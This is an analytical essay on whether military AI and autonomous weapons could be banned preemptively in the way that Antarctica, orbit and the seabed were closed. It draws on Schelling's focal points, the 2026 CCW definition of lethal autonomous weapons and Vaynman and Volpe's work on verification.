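# Prohibiting military AI in advance: how closing a place differs from restricting a general-purpose technology

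## What are preemptive prohibitions, and why compare AI with Antarctica, orbit and the seabed?

Arms control refers to agreements by which states limit their own weapons. These agreements can be treaties, informal promises or unwritten understandings, and they can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), include limits on research, development, production, fielding and use. Fielding means giving a system to operational forces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies early, by keeping nuclear weapons technology from states that lack it. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or keep the weapons, but do not restrict the underlying technology.

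A preemptive prohibition bans a weapon, or a use of one, before any state has fielded it. Most arms control agreements concern weapons that armies already own. Lamberth and Scharre list the cases in which they think states have managed a preemptive ban: blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica or on the moon. Including biological weapons is debatable, since several states had built them before the 1972 convention against them. Four of the seven bans apply to places. A place-based treaty keeps some or all weapons out of a defined area, whatever technology they use. A robot tank in Antarctica would break the rules there just as a crewed one would, and nobody would need to know how its software worked to establish the violation.

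Some people now want to prohibit military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in advance as well. AI is software that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making decisions. It is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. It is also a general-purpose technology, meaning that it improves over time and spreads into many uses, as electricity did. Many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. A centrifuge for enriching uranium can make reactor fuel or bomb material but has few other uses, whereas AI can sort photographs, write software, predict when an aircraft engine will need repair and pick targets for a weapon. Campaigners most often want to ban autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

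### What the three treaties closed

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which took effect in 1961. They agreed to use the continent for peaceful purposes only. The treaty bans military bases, fortifications, military manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon, as well as nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. States may still send soldiers and military equipment for research or other peaceful purposes, and they keep their ordinary rights on the high seas within the treaty area. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, a study of the treaty's influence, describes Antarctica as the world's first and only demilitarised continent.

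The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and had 115 parties by June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. Its parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, but the usual reading covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The rules are much stricter on the moon and other celestial bodies, where states may not build military bases, test weapons or hold military exercises. A ballistic missile may still carry a nuclear warhead through space. The treaty also doesn't expressly ban conventional weapons in orbit, although some analysts read its repeated references to peaceful purposes as excluding weapons of every kind.

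The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971, is the narrowest. Its parties promised not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. It did not ban conventional weapons or listening devices there, or submarines carrying nuclear missiles through the water above.

That narrowness was the result of bargaining. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts in *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Soviet Union proposed in March 1969 to demilitarise the seabed entirely. The United States refused because it regarded surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor as essential to its defence against submarines, and thought nobody could verify so broad a ban. President Nixon wanted a treaty covering only weapons of mass destruction, to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". The roles had been reversed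 over space in 1957, when Western governments proposed reserving it for peaceful and scientific purposes and the Soviet Union, which was about to launch the first satellite and test its first intercontinental missile, refused.

Antarctica is the only one of the three regions where states gave up all military uses, though the moon comes close to being a second case. In orbit and on the seabed, they gave up weapons of mass destruction but kept other military uses. Anyone who cites the three treaties as proof that rivals can close a whole region to military use is relying mostly on Antarctica.

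### Who draws the comparison with AI

The comparison's best-known advocate is Verity Harding, a former global head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind who now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) points out that the superpowers agreed on the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the moon. She sees AI as a similar case because it is a potentially huge scientific advance, arriving amid rivalry between hostile powers, and no one is sure when or how it will arrive. She thinks AI specialists are too quick to assume that diplomats cannot reach agreement now, given that they did so then in a world at least as dangerous.

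Harding also defends the treaty's brevity. Its drafters settled what they could and left the rest, so a legal framework already existed when astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. She acknowledges that this approach had drawbacks later. The drafters did not foresee cheap launches or private companies such as SpaceX, the treaty does not help with space debris, and she doubts that it will last as a framework.

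Harding has continued to make the comparison. Her 2024 book *AI Needs You* discusses lethal autonomous weapons alongside the Outer Space Treaty, as a review in the Morning Star notes. In June 2026 she led an anthology, Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), against the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China. In it she offered the diplomacy of the space race as a better model, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The political scientist Denise Garcia argues more specifically for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, and her precedents include outer space, Antarctica and the oceans.

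Critics reply that AI is a civilian technology and has no location. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz, in an interview about Harding's proposal, that algorithms are already everywhere, unlike rockets in the 1960s, and that businesses increasingly use them to automate their operations. Khan also wanted a standing body that could revise the rules, since any first attempt would soon go out of date. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, quotes a line from Harding's book calling AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman considers this an exaggeration and doubts that either AI or outer space was ever blank.

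*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes furthest, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. It argues that states compete over chips, factories, energy and talent, all of which also serve the civilian economy, and that the same AI model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg say that the language model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. They also object that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would require American companies to comply.

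The technical half of this is a good argument against any treaty on AI as a whole, but it has less force against an application-level ban, which forbids one use of a technology without restricting the technology itself. The political half is weaker when applied generally. Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements as a precedent for cheating, yet the United States made all three place-based treaties with the Soviet Union. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer study behind their 2023 article, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) report that several agreements between Washington and Moscow collapsed after the Cold War, while the multilateral treaties held.

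Harding and her critics are partly arguing about different things. Her argument is mostly about political will, and the 1967 treaty is decent evidence that hostile governments can agree early on rules for a technology whose future they cannot predict. It is not evidence that AI shares the features that made orbit easy to close. The model did not transfer fully even from one place to another. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* finds that later negotiators took broad inspiration from Antarctica but that regional differences limited what they could adapt. In 1969, American negotiators rejected the moon's inspection rules for the seabed. According to FAS, many states already had claims there and many kinds of activity were under way.

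### What makes arms control succeed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth wrote both studies for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and looked to history for the conditions of success. They built on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both considered a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor. Scharre and Lamberth's own framework has two parts, desirability and feasibility.

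A weapon's desirability is its military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which may come from the wounds it causes, the danger to civilians or the risk that it will destabilise a crisis. Nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, because no other weapon can do what a nuclear weapon does. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often on weapons that are not especially valuable. Military value is not the only factor, though. Gas is useful to a commander because it forces an enemy to fight in masks and slows troops down, but most armies still refrain from using it, in large part because the enemy could answer in kind.

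Feasibility depends on four things:

- Clarity: states must know what is off limits, and total bans have generally fared better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- Compliance: armed forces must be able to keep the rule, even by accident. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint was gone.
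- Verification: each state needs some way to check on the others, whether through inspectors or through its own satellites and spies.
- The number of states needed: fewer is easier. In the Cold War the two superpowers could settle most of a treaty between themselves and bring other governments along.

Applied to places, the framework makes the treaties' success look somewhat less impressive. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on taking war into new domains, such as the moon and Antarctica, succeeded only where there was a clear focal point (a line every side could recognise) and weapons had little military value. The seabed negotiations fit this well, since the United States gave up launch sites it had not built and kept the sensors it relied on.

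The framework is better at explaining the past than at forecasting, because a weapon's military value is much easier to judge after a war than before one. Horribleness is no more reliable a guide, as Scharre and Lamberth admit. They can find no clear reason why death by poison should count as worse than many other deaths in war.

Both difficulties are greater when nobody has fielded the weapon. Governments that do not know what a weapon will be worth tend to keep the option open, and drafters may guess wrongly how the technology will develop. Lamberth and Scharre therefore advise writing preemptive bans around a weapon's intended purpose, as states did with blinding lasers, and leaving out technical specifications. But they argue that armies may find it easier to give up a weapon they have not yet built into their forces and do not rely on for defence. Such a weapon also has fewer defenders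 inside the military bureaucracy.

Timing matters a great deal on this view. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. They suggest that military AI may be approaching a favourable period, in which the risks are already visible but autonomous systems are not yet so embedded in military doctrine that no state would accept limits on them. Their data cover the oversight provisions of past treaties, so their claim about the present is a judgement, and the favourable period could be further off than they suggest or already ending.

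### Four tests

The treaties and the framework together suggest what made these places easy to put off limits. A closable domain is anything that has an agreed edge, a visible breach, few parties with stakes inside and a clear moment of entry. It need not be a place, which is why a particular military use of AI might still qualify even if AI as a whole does not. Four tests decide the matter:

1. Boundary: can states agree on where the forbidden area or activity begins?
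2. Visibility: could other states detect a violation?
3. Presence: who already has forces, businesses or other interests inside when someone proposes the ban, and what would they lose by it?
4. Deployment: is there a recognisable moment at which a state passes from permitted research and testing to forbidden fielding?

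## Why is a line on a map easier to agree than a definition of military AI?

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the classic account of why rivals find some boundaries much easier to agree on than others. He described focal points, which are outcomes that each side expects the other to settle on because something makes them stand out. The book is mostly about deterrence and limited war, but this idea applies to any bargain between parties who distrust each other.

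### Two commanders and a river

One of Schelling's puzzles concerns two commanders with forces at different points on the same map. Each wants to occupy as much land as he can and to avoid a battle. They cannot communicate, and each must order his troops to take up a line and fight if they meet opposition. The armies will fight if the two lines overlap, or if the lines leave a large gap, because the position is then unstable. The commanders avoid a battle only if they choose the same line or nearly the same one.

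Any line the two commanders share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing his own line while the other kept to his. Going further forward would start a battle, and stopping short would leave a gap. But the map contains many such lines, and the commanders can't choose among them by the value of the land. Each does best to stop where the other will, so each is trying to predict the other's choice.

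The commanders can get out of this circle because the map has several roads but only one river. A commander who thinks of using a road must still guess which one, whereas each can expect the other to notice the river and to know that he has noticed it too. When Schelling put the problem to a few dozen people, most of them drew their line along the river. The others drew lines that almost never matched, and would nearly always have ended up fighting. The river may well give one commander the better land, but the other accepts it because there is no other line he can count on his opponent to choose. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) states the general rule that when a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared history, culture or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can make it the rational choice.

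Schelling thought that focal points matter even when negotiators can talk, as diplomats can, and so should not need to guess. In most negotiations, each side would accept any of a range of outcomes rather than no agreement, and each knows this about the other. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. A conspicuous position lets him answer further demands with the question "If not here, where?" The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. Schelling called his sample of respondents unscientific, and he extended his argument from silent to open bargaining by analogy, supported by examples such as long negotiations over complicated formulas that end in equal shares. He also acknowledged that the focal point may change once the parties can talk.

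Limits based on a difference in kind tend to hold better than limits set at some point along a scale. In the Second World War, "no gas" needed no explanation. A rule permitting some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, and each army could only have guessed at the other's answers. Nuclear weapons were a harder case, because by 1960 engineers could make them small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists regarded the small ones as another form of artillery. Schelling replied that a limit has to be a place where both sides expect each other to stop, but it doesn't need a physical basis. States could have set a maximum size for nuclear weapons anywhere, so no size stood out the way "none" did. He concluded that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete".

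### Three imperfect edges

Article VI of *The Antarctic Treaty* applies the treaty to everything south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves. Schelling had noticed that parallels of latitude make surprisingly durable stopping places, citing the thirty-eighth parallel in Korea. The sixtieth parallel south also runs entirely through open ocean, so it divides no country. But Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the area, without specifying which naval activities those rights include. A warship doesn't break the treaty merely by crossing the parallel, so the area that states demilitarised is closer to the land and the ice than to everything south of the line.

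Negotiators disagreed about how far from shore a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed should begin. The Soviet draft of March 1969 set the distance at 12 miles, and the American draft of May set it at three. According to FAS, some countries were claiming territorial waters up to 200 miles wide, and the existing conventions were ambiguous. The negotiators settled on 12 miles and used a line that states had already defined. Article II of the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) adopts the outer limit of a zone from a 1958 convention on the law of the sea. Inside that limit, a coastal state could still put nuclear weapons on its own seabed.

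Article IV probably made 12 miles acceptable to governments with much larger claims, because a state that signed the treaty took no position on how far its own waters or anyone else's extended. A government claiming 200 miles could accept the line for nuclear weapons without giving up any claim to fish or oil. *The Antarctic Treaty* similarly provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to territory. In both cases, negotiators agreed where a weapons rule applied without settling the larger dispute about ownership.

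States have never agreed on the altitude at which space begins, though 100 kilometres is a common suggestion. The Outer Space Treaty has worked without an agreed boundary because its central weapons rule concerns orbit, and whether an object is in orbit depends on how it moves. To stay up, a satellite near the Earth must travel sideways at almost eight kilometres a second, and much below 150 kilometres the thin air soon drags it down. Aircraft that rely on air to hold them up fly far lower, so very little stays for long at the altitudes in between.

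Missiles do cross that gap, but the treaty lets them carry warheads through space, so the height at which space begins doesn't matter for them. The military rules for the moon don't depend on an altitude either. Choosing between, say, 80 and 100 kilometres would therefore have made almost no difference so far. The lack of an agreed boundary would matter more if states built vehicles that could linger at those heights, or if they tried to ban every weapon in space, including those that only pass through.

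### Why "no AI" has no edge

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the short, absolute slogans "no AI" and "no gas" are misleadingly similar, because an army knows whether it has released gas but may not know whether a piece of software qualifies as AI. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization".

A government that had promised to keep industry out of war would have had to decide whether it could move soldiers by railway, feed them tinned food or dress them in factory-made cloth. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that states could have separated military from civilian industrialisation even if they had wanted to. A government that promised to keep AI out of war would face the same problem with translation software, maintenance schedules and filters that remove noise from radar images. The definition of AI also changes, because people tend to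 stop calling a task AI once machines do it routinely. An autopilot that would have impressed an earlier generation is now ordinary equipment.

States can still ban a single application of AI. Lamberth and Scharre note that the industrial-age attempts to restrict submarines and aircraft did not fail for lack of a definition, since everyone could tell what a submarine was. A ban on autonomous weapon systems would not require states to define AI, but they would have to agree on how autonomous a weapon must be before the ban covers it.

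### Autonomy by degrees

An attack consists of many tasks. A list in Just Security includes acquiring a possible target, tracking it, identifying it, ranking it against others, deciding when to fire, steering towards it and detonating. Engineers can automate these separately, so two weapons may both be partly autonomous but differ in which tasks they automate.

Take a missile for destroying tanks, and suppose that its designers transfer the crew's decisions to it a little at a time:

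1. The crew picks out one tank and the missile homes in on it. Homing is old technology: the American AIM-9, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft, first saw combat in 1958.
2. The crew picks out a column of tanks. The missile releases smaller munitions above it, and each of these finds a tank for itself. CNAS (2021), the think tank that published Scharre and Lamberth's longer study, describes an American design of this type, in which an army missile would carry six such munitions up to 190 miles.
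3. The crew picks a district and a type of target. The missile circles until its sensors find something that matches.
4. The crew gives the order to stop an armoured advance, and software works out what to attack, where and when.

Most people would call the first version a guided weapon and the fourth an autonomous one, but they would disagree about the second and third. In the second version, a person has chosen the group but not the individual tank. Getting from there to the third may require little change to the missile. The crew can widen the search area from a road to a valley to a province, and can let the search run for a minute or for ten hours. No width or duration stands out as a natural place to stop, the way the river does on the commanders' map.

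Governments have tried to avoid this difficulty by looking at the operator instead of the machine. The American definition rests mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). This is sensible, because nobody has to decide whether a weapon uses AI. A crude sensor wired to a gun can qualify, while a sophisticated program that only advises a gunner does not. But the definition then depends heavily on the word "select". The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) devotes a working paper to what selecting a target means, and the verb recurs in the rival definitions he compares. In the second version of the tank missile, one could say that the crew selected the column as the target, or that the munition selected the tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an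 Overhaul*, finds that the term "autonomous weapons" still has no agreed meaning, even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

### The September 2026 text

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum that works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report containing the latest working definition. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

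Every government in the room accepted the same wording, which was an achievement, and some observers think the wording is good. In a paper for the August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). But the adopted text leaves at least four questions open.

The first question is which parts belong to the weapon. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) required a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The group's chair maintained that the replacement phrase, "operating together", means much the same. Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this. In a modern network, a sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it and whichever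 battery is nearest may fire. The parts of the "system" can change from one attack to the next, and it may not be possible to list them in advance.

Defining systems by their capability causes a separate problem. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the paragraph depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered wording based on its purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. States had taken that purpose-based approach with blinding lasers. EJIL: Talk! points out that the word "capable", read literally, could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might feed information to an autonomous weapon. Governments might then have to give such equipment the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

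Delegates also argued at length over whether to include the verb "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which functions to list was among the most debated questions of the week in September 2025. A system must perform all the listed functions to qualify, so each extra verb narrows the definition. If "identify" is listed, a state could leave identification to a person, automate everything else and say that its weapon fell outside the text. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair put the word back in the draft of December 2025 and added a sentence meant to address this concern, under which a system still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

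The last open question is how a group of targets differs from a category of them. The chair's recorded understanding is that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, within which the system finds its own targets, the system remains an autonomous weapon. This appears to put the third version of the tank missile inside the definition and the second outside it. The distinction is useful, but it depends on what the crew decided before a particular attack, whereas the rest of the paragraph depends on what the weapon can do. A missile that can search a whole district for targets keeps that ability even when its crew aims it at a single column.

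The text is also provisional. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. The wording may well change again, because the CCW's review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" some kind of instrument (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

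### Could states draw the line by convention?

The twelve-mile limit was arbitrary too. There was no physical reason to prefer it to ten, and the United States had asked for three. Schelling accepted that a parallel of latitude or the international date line could serve as a limit where nothing better was available, and he thought tradition, more than physics, set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. On this view, states need only pick a definition of autonomy, write it into a treaty and repeat it until everyone treats it as the obvious limit.

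This could happen. The phrase "select and engage" has already spread from one definition to another. An arbitrary line isn't necessarily a bad one, and Schelling thought governments could strengthen a distinction by talking and acting as though it mattered.

The seabed negotiators had advantages, though, that the delegates in Geneva lack. Once the treaty set the limit at 12 miles, governments could still quarrel about how to measure from a ragged coast, but not about what a mile was. Autonomy has no such unit, so agreement on the word "select" leaves each government to judge what its own weapons do. The 12-mile limit also came from an existing convention. Article IV of the *Seabed Treaty* left the ownership of the waters open but fixed the line where the weapons ban began, whereas the CCW text's proviso about future understandings applies to the definition itself.

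Schelling suggested finding out which limits are conspicuous by asking people to write down, separately, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, with a prize only if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that people who chose a simple, absolute limit would find that others had chosen it too, while those who chose an elaborate one would find few or no matches. If delegates tried this exercise with autonomous weapons, their answers would probably cluster around either no limit at all or a rule that a person must choose every individual target.

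That rule is nearly as plain as "no gas". But designers long ago built munitions that would break it by picking their own tank out of a column, and CNAS counts eight decades of autonomous functions in American weapons. Armies that want to keep such weapons will look for a limit that allows more autonomy, but autonomy increases gradually, and no point along the way stands out as the place to stop.

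## Can other states see a violation?

If governments agreed that a person must choose every individual target, each would still want to know whether the others were complying, and a missile that picks its own tank may look exactly like one that waits for an order. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states can monitor some technologies and not others. They start by observing that almost every technology is dual use. States have made treaties limiting warships and nuclear technology but have failed to limit cyber weapons, even though all three have civilian counterparts, so being dual use explains very little by itself.

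### Detection and disclosure

An arms control agreement has to give each state enough information to catch the others cheating. That information can also help an enemy plan an attack, so governments want to reveal as little as possible. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how much these aims conflict.

Whether other states can see a violation depends partly on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a state could convert the civilian version. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it carries heavy guns and armour, shipyards build it differently from merchant ships, and nobody could turn a cargo vessel into one in a few weeks. A culture of dangerous microbes is hard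 to distinguish, since a laboratory might keep it to develop either a vaccine or a weapon. The harder a technology is to distinguish, the more closely states have to look before they can be confident that nobody is cheating.

The other property is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by the range of uses and by how cheap the technology is to adopt. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology can learn much more than whether a country is complying. Suppose two countries banned armed drones and let each other's inspectors into their drone factories. The inspectors could check whether anyone was fitting weapons, but they would also find out how many drones the country could build in wartime. They might spot weaknesses in its unarmed military drones, and they could learn its manufacturers' trade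 secrets. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learns a good deal about a country's ability to make a bomb but almost nothing about its tanks.

Putting the two properties together gives four combinations:

| | Niche technology (low integration) | Widely used technology (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 cases: rockets since 1970, space technology 1957–70 | Inspection would expose many secrets, but states need little of it. 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles |
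| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection and can afford to allow it. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need close inspection and cannot afford to allow it. 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the industrial revolution, and found 24. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They counted a technology more than once if its character changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

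Rockets are an example of such a change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on long-range missiles. Other scholars credit spy satellites, which were improving at the time. Vaynman and Volpe reply that in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts attributed their new confidence to visible differences between the two kinds of rocket.

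The 16 cases of technologies that are widely used but easy to distinguish fit the theory fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building. In eight of the 16 cases, states relied entirely on their own intelligence. Where they did want inspectors, they restricted them. The armistice that ended the Korean War, for example, let inspection teams count weapons only at designated ports of entry. Vaynman and Volpe treat three of the 16 cases (airships, railcars and torpedoes) as neutral because victors had imposed those limits on defeated countries.

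Results were more mixed for the six niche technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, the rockets of the 1960s or hypersonic vehicles. The nuclear case is the most persuasive. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

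States reached only one agreement in the five dead-zone cases, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe argue that even this exception supports them, because the convention's serious verification problems make it a flawed institution. This argument fits poorly with their treatment of the Outer Space Treaty, which they count as strong support although it has no system for checking what is in orbit. They take the lack of inspections as a sign that detection was easy in space but too hard for biological weapons. They do say that they want to explain the obstacles negotiators face, and not simply whether a treaty results. But a simpler conclusion is that states can sign a treaty in the dead zone and then find that they cannot tell whether others are keeping it. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, a 1979 anthrax outbreak at a Soviet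 biological weapons factory in Sverdlovsk came to light only in 1980, when the convention had been in force for five years.

The groups at the two extremes are also very small, with two cases in one and five in the other. Both include space technology, so much of the contrast between the best and worst prospects depends on what happened in orbit.

### When orbit was nearly empty

Vaynman and Volpe classify space technology from 1957 to 1970 as niche, with military uses that were easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Only governments could afford it, as the first American spy satellite programme cost $850 million in 1960 dollars. Satellites did a few specialised jobs, such as photographing missile sites, and their orbits often showed which job they did. A spy satellite generally had to pass over the poles so that the whole Earth would turn beneath it, and for safety reasons the United States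 launched those satellites from California, whereas many of its best-known civilian missions left from Florida. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst wrote that anyone who knew the signs could usually work out a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information.

Archival records complicate the account that the Outer Space Treaty could do without a formal system for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because American officials trusted their own intelligence. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, describes how a committee of American officials unanimously advised President Kennedy in 1962 against any such ban. The officials said that inspectors might learn about the secret spy satellites and that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Kennedy rejected the advice and questioned whether his government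 had to insist on inspection in every case. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not insist, and the Soviet foreign minister soon proposed a ban in public. The United Nations adopted it as a resolution that October, and the 1967 treaty took over the wording.

The question of whether violations could be detected came up again when the ban was made legally binding. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that in 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not then verify whether such weapons were in orbit. According to a February 1967 memo, it might be impossible to identify a disguised weapon. Yet American negotiators had instructions to walk out if other governments insisted on access to satellites.

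The administration concluded that it could accept this because only a large violation would matter. One bomb in orbit would not upset the balance between two countries with large missile forces. A useful system would need many weapons and extensive supporting activity, which the Soviet Union would find extremely difficult to hide. It also had little reason to try, since missiles on the ground could deliver the same warheads more cheaply and effectively.

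Calling early space technology easy to distinguish therefore slightly overstates the case. American officials could expect to notice a large programme, but they could not count on detecting a lone disguised bomb. Although satellites still had few uses, the risks of disclosure were serious enough for the United States to prefer no inspections. It could accept that only because it thought a small violation would not matter.

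### The size of a seabed launcher

American negotiators made almost the same argument about the ocean floor in 1969. According to FAS, they held that any structure capable of handling nuclear devices would have to be large and elaborate, and that installing it would take extensive work that would be hard to hide. They also thought one or two weapons would not be worth breaking the treaty for, so a state that cheated would probably build several.

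The argument worked only for the narrow ban the United States wanted. A launcher might be easy to spot, but to verify a ban on all military equipment, inspectors would have had to examine every cable and sensor on the seabed.

Smaller countries doubted that they could check compliance with even the narrow ban. Article III of the treaty lets them ask another state for help or use United Nations procedures, but in practice they would depend heavily on the few navies able to search the deep ocean. A review conference in 1977 concluded that the treaty had been effective in its first five years. That is only weak evidence for the American argument, because a treaty against something few governments want to do is easy to keep. Still, the argument is plausible for both places, since a violation large enough to be worth committing would probably be visible.

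### The same orbit after 1970

In the 1970s spacecraft began to do much more. Crews lived on space stations and practised meeting and docking with other craft, and a vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. GPS satellites came to serve both soldiers and civilians. Armed forces used satellites to guide weapons and direct conventional troops, while businesses began to sell satellite services to shipping companies and surveyors. Vaynman and Volpe therefore move space technology after 1970 into the dead zone. The ambiguity has continued. In 2018 a British spacecraft tested a net and a small harpoon for clearing debris, and either could in principle disable a working satellite.

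The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The first attempt went furthest. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes three rounds of talks, in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, to count as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove that they would never use it to attack a satellite. They also suspected that the Soviets might be hiding something on their own spacecraft.

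Vaynman and Volpe argue that these disputes had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 damaged relations. There is some evidence against this. On 17 May 1979 the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna round was making progress and that the delegations had begun work on a joint draft, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Diplomats have reasons to sound hopeful, though, and the round ended a month later without a treaty. But *ASAT Arms Control* gives other reasons for the failure. The United States considered the Soviet weapon operational, while its own more promising weapon was untested. A permanent ban on tests might have left the Americans behind for good. Neither government formally withdrew, but the talks never resumed after the invasion of Afghanistan and the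 collapse of American support for the SALT II missile treaty.

The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on space weapons to the United Nations in August 1981, but the United States refused to negotiate on it. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo for the White House, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance may have prompted the proposal. The draft banned only weapons stationed in orbit, so both countries could have kept interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, would have abolished anti-satellite systems altogether, but it did not define them.

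President Reagan explained his reluctance in a March 1984 letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984). He cited significant difficulties of verification and the threat from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces. His administration also argued that it needed its own anti-satellite weapon, and better monitoring would not have removed that motive. Lamberth and Scharre would describe this as a matter of desirability, meaning that the administration valued the weapon too much to give it up.

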